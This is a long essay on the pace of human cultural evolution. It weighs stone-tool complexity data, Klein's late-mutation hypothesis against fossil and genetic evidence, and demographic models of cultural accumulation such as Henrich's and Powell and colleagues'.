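Beads, glue and paintings survive too rarely to show whether technology as a whole was speeding up. Stone tools are better evidence because stone lasts under almost any conditions. *Exploring the utility of unretouched lithic flakes as markers of cultural change* describes them as the most continuous and abundant archaeological record. That record starts about 3.3 million years ago at Lomekwi in Kenya, so archaeologists can compare the pace of change before and after *Homo sapiens* appeared.

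The early part of the series seems to be unbroken. The Oldowan, a tradition of striking simple flakes from cores, began about 2.9 million years ago. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the craft.

Archaeologists have four main ways to measure change in stone tools:

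- They count the types of tool and core in an assemblage, meaning the artifacts from one site or layer.
- They count the steps that toolmakers needed to produce a tool.
- They measure how much cutting edge toolmakers got from a given volume of stone.
- They date the beginning and end of an industry, a set of tools that archaeologists treat as one tradition.

These measures can diverge. A toolmaker who finds a way to make the same blade with fewer blows has improved the technique, but the step count goes down.

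### Counting the steps

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, used step counts to date the start of cumulative culture. They reasoned that a technique must be cumulative if it has more steps than toolmakers could manage without inherited knowledge, so they needed a step count for each technique and a baseline for that limit.

Jonathan Paige had developed the method in his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022). He scored 56 toolmaking sequences from published descriptions, using a list of 33 possible steps, such as rotating the core, preparing the surface where the blow will land, and blunting an edge. He marked each step as present or absent, so repeating a step did not raise the score. The Lomekwi sequence scores 2, because the toolmakers rested the stone on an anvil and hit it with a hammerstone. A blade-making sequence from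 Finland, about 10,000 years old, scores 19. Its makers shaped the front and back of the core, probably detached blades by several methods, including pressure, and reworked some of the blades.

The baseline came partly from chimpanzees. Some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes for catching termites in up to six steps, such as clipping the stick to length and fraying its end with their teeth. Nut-cracking takes two steps, using a hammer and using an anvil. Another part of the baseline came from an experiment in which a knapper (a person who flakes stone) struck large flakes from randomly chosen points on a core. The sequences had up to five steps, and some of the results looked like hand axes or prepared cores. The 2024 paper also used experiments with inexperienced knappers. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*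 (2024) gives the whole baseline as one to six steps.

Before 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used 2 to 4 steps, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. From then until about 600 ka they used 4 to 7, which overlaps with the baseline and slightly exceeds it. After 600 ka they used 5 to 18, according to the university, although Scientific American gives 19 for the Finnish blades. Paige and Perreault concluded that people relied on cumulative culture by at least 600 ka.

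Paige's dissertation divides time differently and also counts types of tool and core, from a list of 21, in 1,195 assemblages:

| Period | Steps per sequence: median (range) | Types per assemblage: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 770,000 years ago | 5 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) |
| 770 to 12 ka | 10 (5–15) | 5 (1–17) |
| Since 12 ka | 11.5 (6–19) | 8 (1–16) |

The median number of steps doubled between the first period and the second, then rose only slightly in the Holocene. The longest sequences are all from the Holocene, and Paige connects them with farming villages and specialist craftsmen. These cannot fully explain the long sequences, since the Finnish blade makers lived thousands of years before farming reached their region. The known assemblage with the most types, from Twin Rivers in Zambia, is about 200,000 years old, although typical toolkits later came to include more types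 than before. The high count at Twin Rivers may be misleading, since one layer can mix tools left by many unrelated groups.

### The dispute over 600,000 years

The dissertation put the crossing of the baseline at about 1.8 million years ago, not 600 ka, apparently because it used a different criterion. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda were using seven steps at that time, one more than the chimpanzees' six, and Paige counted that as exceeding the baseline. The later paper estimated when tools became significantly more complex than the baseline. A one-step margin is also fragile, because fraying a stick and preparing a core each count as one step, although nobody has shown that they are equally hard to learn. If the termite probe took seven steps instead of six, nothing in Paige's sample would exceed the baseline until after 770 ka.

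Some researchers think cumulative culture began earlier. *Archaeology and the origins of human cumulative culture* tested for copying at three Oldowan sites at Gona in Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years old. Paige thinks the result means that differences between the sites may reflect traditions that toolmakers learned from one another. Copying alone does not make culture cumulative, though, because a group can faithfully pass on a technique without improving it. *Earliest evidence of human occupations and technological complexity* reports partly prepared cores in Europe more than a million years ago, with no gradual trend toward complexity. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures might have been cumulative before stone tools were, but would have left no trace.

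Other work suggests that the important changes came later or in stages. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed how people would have had to teach 103 Paleolithic practices. They concluded that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words, by 600 ka, but that 200 to 100 ka was the tipping point for modern language. They acknowledge that their own experience affects which skills they judge difficult. They also describe the archaeologist Ceri Shipton's argument that some Paleolithic traditions accumulated improvements while others stayed the same or changed in cycles.

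Sterelny and Hiscock deny that there was a threshold that could be dated, because they think cumulative learning became established slowly. They also give a reason to doubt that toolmaking with more steps is harder, which is that mistakes may be easier to fix in a longer sequence. A toolmaker with a prepared core can often correct an error by preparing the core again, whereas a mistake in shaping a hand axe is difficult to fix.

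The order of events matters more for the lag than the date. On any of the earlier estimates, people were building on inherited knowledge at least 300,000 years before Jebel Irhoud. Neanderthals also built on inherited knowledge. Their sequences have 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, compared with 7 to 15 and a median of 10 for *Homo sapiens* before the Holocene. These figures come from small samples of six Neanderthal sequences and eleven from *Homo sapiens*. In the larger sample of tool types, *Homo sapiens* had a median of 8, against 6.5 for Neanderthals and their close relatives. Paige called this difference insignificant, although his reported p-value of 0.02 would meet the usual standard for significance.

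### The Acheulean

The long period before step counts rose is mostly the Acheulean, the tradition of hand axes and other large cutting tools. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the first examples to about 1.76 million years ago and cites a statistical estimate that the tradition began 1.82 million years ago. The Middle Stone Age began to replace it in Africa between about 320,000 and 280,000 years ago. The Acheulean therefore lasted almost 1.5 million years, nearly five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

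One explanation for this sameness is that toolmakers had little to pass on. Random flaking can produce something like a simple hand axe, so people could have kept reinventing the form. This explanation fits later hand axes less well. Emory University (2021) describes hand axes from about 500,000 years ago as symmetrical, teardrop-shaped and carefully thinned, and modern knappers need extended practice to learn to make one.

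The sameness also comes partly from how archaeologists name industries. They often identify an industry by a marker tool, so any assemblage with hand axes tends to count as Acheulean, whatever else its makers were doing. Key lists several innovations within the period. People were regularly making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, striking large flakes from prepared cores in southern Africa from about 900,000 years ago, and making wooden spears and digging sticks by at least 400,000 years ago. At Jaljulia in Israel, late Acheulean toolmakers used hand axes as cores, which *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets as evidence of cumulative culture.

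Neighboring groups may have differed as well. In Britain, only some sites from a warm period a little over 300,000 years ago have hand axes. *The Occurrence of Non-handaxe Assemblages Early in the Purfleet Interglacial* argues that only some groups inherited a tradition of making them, unless the local stone or the work people did at each site explains the difference.

These discoveries make the Acheulean less uniform, but change was still very slow. The innovations Key identifies are hundreds of thousands of years apart, and people went on making hand axes throughout.

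### How long industries lasted

Later industries were much shorter-lived. Dividing 100,000 years by an industry's lifespan gives a simple turnover rate, the number of successive industries of that length that would fit in 100,000 years. The table gives this rate for the Acheulean, the Mousterian (the main flake industry of the European Middle Paleolithic, with dates from *The Mousterian in North-Western Tuscany*) and several later traditions.

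| Industry | Approximate lifespan in years | Turnover per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Acheulean in Africa | 1,460,000 | 0.07 |
| Mousterian in Europe | 210,000–260,000 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Early phase at Varsche Rivier | 12,000 | 8 |
| Still Bay | 7,000 | 14 |
| Howiesons Poort | 7,000 | 14 |
| Upper Paleolithic phases in Europe | 3,000–5,000 | 20–33 |

The Upper Paleolithic figures come from Mellars's estimate of how often toolkits changed conspicuously. People in northern Asia used small stone tools from about 18,000 or 17,000 years ago until after 14,000 years ago, which gives a similar result.

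In Europe, toolkit turnover seems to have risen at least 40-fold when the Upper Paleolithic replaced the Mousterian. But the Upper Paleolithic rate was only about twice that of the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort in southern Africa, where toolkits were already changing quickly before 50 ka.

The southern African industries are not typical of the whole Middle Stone Age. Sterelny and Hiscock describe a basic set of skills that spread widely across Africa early on, followed by more regional innovations between 200 and 100 ka and a faster pace after about 100 ka. The result also depends strongly on how industries are labeled. Treating the Middle Stone Age as a single industry would give a lifespan of 270,000 years and a turnover of 0.4, about the same as for the Mousterian.

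### Why older change looks slower

Even with consistent labels, older periods would tend to look slower than recent ones. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, demonstrated the reason using 573 rates of change in artifacts, including the widths of stone points, the thickness of pots and the lengths of houses. He calculated each rate as

rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at two dates and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. The unit is the darwin, which biologists also use for changes in animals' bodies.

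Suppose the average spear point in a region widens from 40 to 44 millimeters in a century and then stays at 44 for 900 years. An archaeologist who compares samples from the start and end of that first century would calculate a rate of about 950 darwins. One who compares samples from the start and end of the whole millennium would calculate about 95. If the points had narrowed back to 40 millimeters by the end of the millennium, the second archaeologist would find no change.

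Both effects are common. Fashions reverse, and a point can become only so wide before it is useless, while the time in the denominator can grow without limit. Perreault found that the typical rate is proportional to Δ*t* raised to the power of about −0.6. Over one year, it is about 22,000 darwins, a change of 2 percent. Over 1,000 years, it is about 350 darwins, which is 63 times lower, although the total change is larger, at 42 percent.

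This matters for claims of acceleration because archaeologists usually have to measure older change over longer intervals. Fewer old layers survive, and their dates are less precise. The date for Jebel Irhoud has a margin of error of 34,000 years either way, so archaeologists could not measure the lifespan of an industry that lasted 5,000 years around that time. Perreault's formula implies that an archaeologist comparing layers 1,000 years apart will find change about ten times faster than one comparing layers 50,000 years apart, even if the underlying pace was the same.

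That calculation extrapolates from Perreault's results, which come largely from North American sites of recent millennia, to much older tools and longer intervals. He himself claimed only that the effect explains at least part of the apparent speeding up. He also noted that archaeologists may miss the fastest changes, because a sudden change in tools can look like the arrival of new people.

The effect does not explain the rise in step counts, because step counts are not rates. However, Paige is more likely to have missed short-lived complex techniques from before 770 ka than later ones, because only 12 of his 56 sequences are that old, even though that period covers more than three-quarters of the time studied.

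### Whether stone tools changed faster at 300 or 50 ka

Paige tried to date the acceleration directly. He identified when the number of steps in toolmaking reached each new high and estimated when new highs began to come faster. From the raw data, he estimated with 90 percent probability that the change occurred between 740 and 40 ka. That range includes Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture, the origin of *Homo sapiens* and the supposed revolution at 50 ka. When he allowed for errors and reduced the number of recent sites to match the number of older ones, the range expanded to almost the whole 3.3 million years, although the last million years remained the most likely period.

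The series is therefore too coarse to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate steps. *Game-Changing Innovations* notes that the same record can look stepwise at one timescale and not at another, and that long quiet periods often contain smaller bursts of change. The best-supported rise in complexity came in the Middle Pleistocene, after about 770 or 600 ka. Evidence is weaker for a small rise around 1.8 million years ago and for faster regional turnover after 100 ka.

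The step counts show no sign of a worldwide jump near 50 ka, though Paige had only eleven *Homo sapiens* sequences from before the Holocene and could easily have missed a modest rise. Paige cites a study that measured how many levels of planning a technique involves and ranked the prepared-core methods of the Middle Paleolithic above the blade-making of the Upper Paleolithic. Knudson (2024), in *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology*, describes another study of stone tools that found gradual development where earlier accounts described a revolution. Symbolic objects may also have followed a different course from stone tools. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that poor preservation of older objects does not explain the rapid increase in symbolic artifacts after 45 ka.

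The change closest in time to the origin of *Homo sapiens* is the start of the Middle Stone Age, about 320 to 280 ka, when prepared cores became common and hand axes began to disappear. Shea dates the growing complexity of stone tools to about the same time. But some southern African toolmakers were preparing cores hundreds of thousands of years earlier, and Neanderthals in Europe adopted similar methods at about the same time as people in Africa. Prepared cores therefore probably did not become common because of a trait unique to *Homo sapiens*.

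## Skulls, genomes and the late mutation hypothesis

Stone tools show no worldwide jump near 50 ka, but a change in the brain might have affected speech or imagination without much altering how people struck flakes. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, has made the best-known case for such a change. Researchers can test his hypothesis against skulls and genomes.

### Klein's argument

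Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, proposed that a change in the organization of the brain about 50 ka gave people the full modern capacity for culture. He suspected that the change made rapid, grammatical speech possible. In his account, people with this change could innovate far more readily, which allowed them to spread from Africa and replace the Neanderthals and other humans of Eurasia. In a 2000 paper excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), he attributed both the new behavior and the expansion to "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation".

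He had two main reasons. First, earlier advances in behavior had roughly coincided with growth in the brain. The oldest stone tools then known, for example, appeared about when brains began to expand in early *Homo*, some 2.5 million years ago. Second, the relation between anatomy and behavior seemed to change about 50 ka. Until then both had evolved slowly together, but afterwards skeletons stayed much the same while culture changed quickly.

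Klein also thought a late change would explain why people stayed in Africa so long. People with modern or nearly modern skeletons lived in Africa and Israel by about 100,000 years ago, but they did not spread farther for another 40,000 years or more. Neanderthals may have replaced the people in Israel. The oldest securely dated ornaments Klein knew of were ostrich-eggshell beads from Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya, about 46,000 years old. They were a few thousand years older than the first European ornaments, as he would expect if the change began in Africa.

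Other archaeologists proposed that people had long been capable of modern behavior but began to use that capacity fully only after some social or technological change. Klein found this circular, because it did not explain why society or technology had changed so suddenly. A mutation needs no such explanation, since mutations occur at random. But for the same reason, anyone can propose an unseen mutation to explain any sudden change in the archaeological record, so the hypothesis needs independent support.

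Klein admitted that evidence of a late change in the brain would be hard to find. The brain had reached roughly its present size more than 150,000 years ago, so any later change must have been in its internal organization. Fossil skulls reveal little about that, and he called the neurological meaning of their different shapes "unknown and perhaps unknowable".

### The evidence Klein would accept

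Klein would accept only fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented layers as evidence of modern behavior before 50 ka. A single bead might have slipped down from a younger layer without the excavators noticing, and natural damage occasionally looks like crude engraving.

In 1995 Klein thought the most serious obstacle to his view was Katanda, a group of sites in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Excavators had found carefully shaped barbed bone points and evidence of fishing there, and dated them to between 155 and 90 ka. Klein conceded that if the dates were right, modern behavior and modern anatomy might have appeared together by 100 ka. But he found it odd that larger collections from other African sites of that age contained neither shaped bone tools nor signs of fishing.

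His standard is reasonable, but later finds seem to meet it, including the shell beads from El Mnasra and the engraved eggshell flasks of southern Africa.

Klein and Steele (2013), in *Archaeological shellfish size and later human evolution in Africa*, responded differently to such finds, arguing that the early innovations, whatever abilities they required, had not helped people survive and reproduce. Their evidence was the size of shellfish people had eaten on the South African coast. Limpets and turban shells can take a decade or more to reach full size, so heavy collecting leaves mostly small ones. If more people are collecting, the average shell in their rubbish should be smaller.

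The shells did become smaller. Typical goat's eye limpets were 69 to 78 millimeters long at Middle Stone Age sites and 56 to 67 millimeters at Later Stone Age sites. The lids of turban shells shrank from 37–44 millimeters to 20–33. Shells from the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort were among the largest, which suggests that the makers of the beads and engravings lived in small populations. Klein and Steele concluded that population growth had not caused those innovations. They suggested that climate or a change in the genome might explain the greater burst of innovation after 60 to 50 ka.

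However, all the Later Stone Age shells in this comparison are from the last 12,000 years, because the sea has drowned most of the coastal sites from 60 to 12 ka. The shells therefore show that the population grew at some point during a gap of nearly 50,000 years, but not that it grew at the start. Klein and Steele predicted that a site from the missing period would show an abrupt fall in shell size at or just after the beginning of the Later Stone Age.

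### The shape of the braincase

Skulls have been more informative than Klein expected, at least about shape. Researchers can use CT scans to make an endocast, a virtual cast of the space inside the braincase. They mark matching points on each cast, remove differences in overall size and compare the positions of the points. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology summarized the differences between Neanderthals and modern humans in a single score for roundness, or globularity, according to the institute's *Frequently asked questions* (2018).

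Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, examined endocasts from 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) gives most of the ages in the table and reports a comparison group of 89 present-day people.

| Approximate age | Fossils | Brain size | Brain shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315–195 ka | 3, from Jebel Irhoud and Omo | Within today's range | Long and low |
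| 120–115 ka | 4, including skulls from Skhul and Qafzeh | Within today's range | Intermediate |
| 36–8 ka | 13 | Within today's range | Within today's range |

Neubauer and colleagues concluded that the brain had reached modern size by about 300 ka, but its rounded shape evolved gradually and reached today's range between about 100 and 35 ka. They noted that this roughly matched the archaeological evidence for modern behavior.

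The sequence is evidence against a single change at 50 ka, because the skulls were already becoming rounder before then. But the sample has no skulls from the long interval between the second and third groups, so the last part of the change could have been steady or could have happened within a few thousand years. The range of 100 to 35 ka mostly reflects this gap in the fossils.

It is also unclear what a rounder brain could do that a longer one could not. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, an essay about the study, Neubauer describes endocasts as "mute about internal brain organization".

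### Whether the brain or the face changed

The face and the base of the skull may also change the shape of the braincase. In *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022) separated their influence from the brain's by studying children. The brain almost stops growing at age five or six, around the time the first permanent molars come in, but the face and skull base grow until adulthood. In living people, the brain becomes round before birth and in early infancy. If a late evolutionary change in brain development produced this shape, the braincases of early *Homo sapiens* children should already have looked different from those of children today.

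The team digitally restored the 160,000-year-old skulls of an adult and a child of six or seven from Herto. They compared these skulls and fossils from Skhul and Qafzeh to 125 recent skulls and to those of other extinct humans. The endocasts of the three early *Homo sapiens* children did not differ significantly in shape from those of modern children (p = 0.36), but the early adults' endocasts did differ significantly from those of modern adults (p = 0.002).

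Zollikofer and colleagues concluded that the brain had changed little in at least 160,000 years. The early adults had larger faces, which kept growing after the brain had nearly stopped and made the braincase longer and lower. Faces may have shrunk later because people ate softer food and chewed less, or because they needed less oxygen and so had smaller nasal passages. Skulls also became somewhat rounder when people took up farming, which researchers have also linked to softer food.

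This is a strong objection to treating a round skull as evidence of a new kind of brain, but it relies on only three fossil children. Their endocasts were at the edge of the modern range, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The relative size of the face accounted for 46 percent of the variation in endocast shape across the whole sample, which included *Homo erectus* and Neanderthals. The adults from Herto and Qafzeh were still outside the modern range after the team corrected for relative face size. The team also had no data for the skulls from Jebel Irhoud, so a change in the brain between 300 and 160 ka remains possible.

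Genetic evidence also suggests that brain development affects roundness. Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, scored brain scans from several thousand living adults for roundness. People with certain fragments of Neanderthal DNA had slightly less rounded brains. These fragments affect the activity of genes involved in producing neurons and insulating nerve fibers. The study did not show that the difference in shape affects how people think.

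### FOXP2

Geneticists can look directly for a late mutation that affected the brain, and the first candidate was in the gene FOXP2. In 2001 Cecilia Lai and colleagues traced a severe speech disorder in a British family to a fault in it. Klein and the writer Blake Edgar took the discovery as a sign that a single mutation could underlie modern speech. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that a gene whose failure disrupts language need not be the cause of language, just as the plug on a television is not the source of the picture.

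Wolfgang Enard and colleagues (2002) then found that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids. They inferred from the pattern of variation around the gene in living people that the human version had spread recently. Stanford Magazine's *New Evidence Supports Klein* (2002) gave the date as around 100,000 years ago. Klein said the result showed that genes could have changed the mind after the brain reached its full size. He predicted that the last important changes would turn out to be about 50,000 years old.

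Later studies undermined the evidence for a recent date. In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both FOXP2 changes in DNA from two Neanderthals from El Sidrón in Spain, so the human version is probably older than the split between the two lineages. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) traced the apparent recent date to the 2002 study's sample of only 20 people, few of them African. The sign of recent selection disappeared in a larger and more varied sample. FOXP2 matters for speech, but it provides no evidence that speech changed late.

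### TKTL1 and NOVA1

With complete Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes, geneticists could search for changes that only modern humans have. Kay Prüfer and colleagues listed 96 such changes in proteins in 2014. Two have since attracted attention because they affect genes that are active in the brain.

Anneline Pinson and colleagues (2022) studied the gene TKTL1, whose protein differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. When they put each version into the developing brains of mice and ferrets, the modern one produced more of a type of stem cell that generates neurons in the outer layer of the brain. They also grew organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue, with the Neanderthal version, and these had fewer of the stem cells and fewer neurons.

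Organoids model early development and cannot show what an adult brain would be like. Roberto Herai and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a few living people carry the older version with no obvious effects. Pinson and colleagues replied that they had shown an effect on developing brain tissue, and that its consequences for adults were a separate question. But if people with the older version can live ordinary modern lives, the new one cannot be essential to a modern mind.

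NOVA1 helps neurons edit the RNA from which they make proteins. Yoko Tajima and colleagues (2025) gave mice the modern human version, which also differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. These mice called differently from ordinary mice, both as pups separated from their mothers and as adult males courting females. The team also found altered editing of RNA from several genes connected with vocal behavior.

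The experiment is evidence that this small change can affect vocal behavior in a living animal. But the changed calls are not necessarily better, and mice do not learn a language from their parents. In a database of 650,058 people, the team found only six without the modern version, and nobody knows how those six speak. Cleber Trujillo and colleagues (2021) had earlier put the older version into organoids and reported large effects, but those results are also disputed because critics suspected that the gene editing itself had damaged the cells.

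None of these experiments dates a change to 50 ka. Nearly everyone has the modern versions of TKTL1 and NOVA1, including populations that separated long before 50 ka, which suggests that the changes are much older.

### When living populations separated

The deepest known division among living people is between the Khoe-San, the indigenous hunter-gatherers and herders of southern Africa, and everyone else. Geneticists estimate its age by counting the differences between genomes and dividing by the mutation rate. Published estimates range from about 100,000 to 300,000 years or more, with many between 110,000 and 140,000. Carina Schlebusch and colleagues (2017) obtained one of the oldest, 260,000 to 350,000 years, using the genome of a boy who lived in South Africa about 2,000 years ago. Aaron Ragsdale and colleagues (2023) dated the division to between 120,000 and 135,000 years ago.

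The estimates differ partly because populations rarely separate all at once. Ragsdale and colleagues think living people descend from at least two African populations that exchanged members over hundreds of thousands of years. But Swapan Mallick and colleagues (2016) found that some living populations were already substantially separate by 100,000 years ago, and noted that this was well before the usual date for behavioral modernity.

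This extends the argument Renfrew made about the people who left Africa. Khoe-San people have the same capacity for language, art and invention as everyone else. If that capacity depended on a mutation, their ancestors must either have had it before the division or have acquired it afterwards. A mutation that arose in eastern Africa at 50 ka could have spread fairly easily to everyone outside Africa, since their ancestors still formed one population when they mixed with Neanderthals. It is much harder to explain how it would have become universal in southern Africa.

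### Could a late mutation have reached everyone?

People who move and have children with their neighbors can carry a useful mutation from one population to another, and even a little contact may be enough to introduce it. How long it then takes to become universal depends on how useful it is. A standard approximation for a population that mixes freely is

T ≈ 2 ln(2N) / s

where T is the time in generations, N is the number of breeding adults and s is the advantage that each copy of the mutation gives its carriers. If s is 0.01, people with one copy leave 1 percent more surviving children, on average, than people with none. The table assumes 10,000 breeding adults and 29 years per generation.

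| Advantage per copy | Time to become universal |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 57,000 years |
| 2 percent | 29,000 years |
| 5 percent | 11,500 years |
| 10 percent | 5,700 years |

A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago with a 1 percent selective advantage would still not be universal today. With a 5 percent advantage it would be, but it would have taken nearly 6,000 years to reach half of all gene copies. Real populations were spread across a continent, so the mutation would have taken longer than these estimates to spread.

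Southern Africans also seem to have been isolated for most of this period. Mattias Jakobsson and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of 28 people who lived there between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Those who lived more than 1,400 years ago fell outside the range of genetic variation found in people today, as one would expect if few outsiders had joined them. They could still have had a small amount of earlier contact with outsiders, which might have introduced one very useful mutation.

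Such a mutation should have left a trace, because a mutation that spreads quickly carries the neighboring DNA with it, and everyone inherits that stretch from the person in whom the mutation arose. David Reich describes a search for such stretches in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018). Apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, he and Mallick found no part of the genome that everyone had inherited from a single ancestor who lived less than about 320,000 years ago. They could not examine the parts that are hard to read accurately, so a late mutation might be hidden there. But their result is probably the best evidence against Klein's original hypothesis. It also implies that changes practically everyone shares, such as the one in NOVA1, are probably at least as old as the first fossils of the species.

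### A change in many genes

Klein (2019) has since proposed a version that does not require a single mutation. *Population structure and the evolution of Homo sapiens in Africa* suggests that changes in climate repeatedly broke up African populations and mixed them in new ways, and that one of these mixtures combined genes that together improved thinking or communication. In this account, when the combination became universal in the ancestors of modern people, it set off the Later Stone Age and the expansion into Eurasia.

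A late genetic change involving many genes is harder to refute than a single mutation, because selection can make each of many variants slightly more common without leaving an obvious trace. But each parent passes on only half of their genes to a child, so a favorable combination breaks up unless selection makes the individual variants more common. Those variants would also need to have become common among the ancestors of the Khoe-San.

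That could have happened without much contact if the genes were already present everywhere and selection favored them in each population. But then something must have favored the same genes in separate places, and a shared change in how people lived is an obvious possibility. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* asks whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it. A clear recent example of culture leading to genetic change is the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which became common after people began keeping dairy animals. Similarly, once people relied on talking and teaching, selection might have favored genes that made both easier.

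Some genetic data seem to support recent selection on the mind, but the variants involved cannot explain an ability that all living people share. Hawks, in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, discusses a study by Ilan Libedinsky and colleagues of the ages of genetic variants associated with human traits. The ages cluster in two periods, one about 1.1 million years ago and the other within the last 150,000 years. Researchers find such associations by comparing people who have a variant with people who do not, so these are variants that many living people lack.

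An early biological change fits the results of these tests best. The ancestors of all living people probably acquired the genetic basis of modern language and thought before their lineages separated, by about 100 ka at the latest and possibly by 300 ka. Selection may have continued to refine these abilities afterwards, but populations separated for more than 100,000 years still have the same basic capacities. An early change could help explain how *Homo sapiens* came to differ from Neanderthals, but it cannot explain why ornaments, art and complex tools became common so much later.

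## Mathematical models of population and culture

The demographic hypothesis holds that the size and connectedness of populations govern how much culture people can build and keep. This could explain the lag without a late change in the brain. Mathematical models cannot show that this happened in the Pleistocene, but they can show whether, and under what conditions, it could have.

### Copying the best toolmaker

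*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) presents the most influential model of why people in Tasmania seem to have lost many of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. The model has N learners, each with some level of skill at a craft, such as making nets. In every generation, all of them try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few become more skilled through luck or experiment.

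Henrich described the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward high skill. Its parameter α is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied, so it is large for crafts that are hard to learn. Its parameter β is the spread of the results, which is large when learners make very different mistakes.

The change in average skill over one generation has two parts. The best of N people is better than the average person by about β ln N, so copying the best raises the average by that amount. But learners fall short of the best person by α − 0.577β on average. (This is less than α because the few lucky learners in the long tail pull the average up.) Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

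change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows only if N is larger than a critical number:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table gives this number for three crafts of increasing difficulty. The last column, calculated from the same distribution, gives the odds that a learner surpasses the person they copied.

| α/β | Learners needed | Odds of surpassing the person copied |
|---|---|---|
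| 5 | 83 | 1 in 150 |
| 7 | 616 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 1 in 8,100 |

At the critical number, somebody surpasses the old master in about 43 percent of generations, which is just enough to offset the losses in the rest.

If β is 1 and the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, skill in a craft with an α of 7 still improves, but by 0.5 per generation instead of 1.9. Skill in a craft with an α of 8 declines by 0.5 per generation instead of improving by 0.9. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest crafts while still improving its easier ones.

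N is the number of people who learn a given craft from one another, not the total population. Henrich estimated that a society of 4,000 people would have only about 800 learners of a given craft, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practice it. But N can be much larger than a single band if bands meet often enough to learn from one another.

The model could explain why innovations in the African Middle Stone Age were short-lived. In a population below the critical number, gifted people might invent a technique repeatedly, but their pupils would lose it each time, so archaeologists would rarely find any trace of it.

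However, the same equation is equally consistent with a late change in the brain. If people became better at copying, so that α/β for some craft fell from 9 to 7, they could sustain that craft with 616 learners instead of 4,550. Better teaching or a richer language would have the same effect. Henrich assumed that all human groups had the same cognitive abilities, so his model cannot be evidence that they did.

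The model also does not produce a takeoff, because skill rises or falls by the same amount in every generation as long as α, β and N stay the same.

### Groups linked by migration

Pleistocene foragers lived in many small groups rather than one large one. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, therefore adapted Henrich's model to a simulated landscape where people moved between groups. Each child first learned from a parent, then had a chance to learn from a more skilled adult, and was most likely to choose the most skilled one. Everyone started with a skill of 10, so an average above 10 after 100 generations meant that skill had accumulated. Because chance affected the outcome, they averaged the results of 100 runs of each simulation.

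Powell and colleagues found that adding groups to the simulated landscape made little difference once there were about 50, so they used 100 in all later runs. Average skill depended more on how densely the groups were packed and how much people moved between them. In one set of runs, half of the landscape had a density of 0.02, in the simulation's own units, and the other half had a density of 0.002. People could cross between the halves, yet average skill stayed higher on the denser side at every level of difficulty tested. Likewise, when both halves had equal density, average skill was higher in the half where people traveled farther. Complex culture could therefore flourish in one region and not in the next, even if people in both had the same abilities and were in contact.

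Powell and colleagues then compared the model with population estimates from mitochondrial DNA. These estimates put Europe's effective population, a genetic measure that is usually much smaller than the actual population, at about 2,900 people at 45 ka. That is one person per 3,100 square kilometers. They took this as the density people needed for Upper Paleolithic culture and calculated when other regions had reached it:

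| Region | Critical density reached | Modern behavior in the record, as known in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101 ka | First signs from about 90 ka, perhaps earlier |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40 ka | Roughly the same time |
| Southern Asia | 52 ka | About 30 ka |
| Northern and central Asia | 40 ka | About 22 ka |

They claimed that population could explain why modern traits appeared early in southern Africa and later disappeared, why such traits became established at different dates elsewhere, and why they came so long after modern anatomy evolved.

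The match is weaker than it looks, partly because the dates for the two Asian regions are about 20,000 years too early. Powell and colleagues suggested that the genetic method had overestimated population there, or that groups in southern Asia had too little contact. The 95 percent range for the European figure, from 280 to 15,900 people, is so wide that the critical density could be very different. Europe's density at 45 ka was also probably not what people needed to build Upper Paleolithic culture, since they had brought much of it with them.

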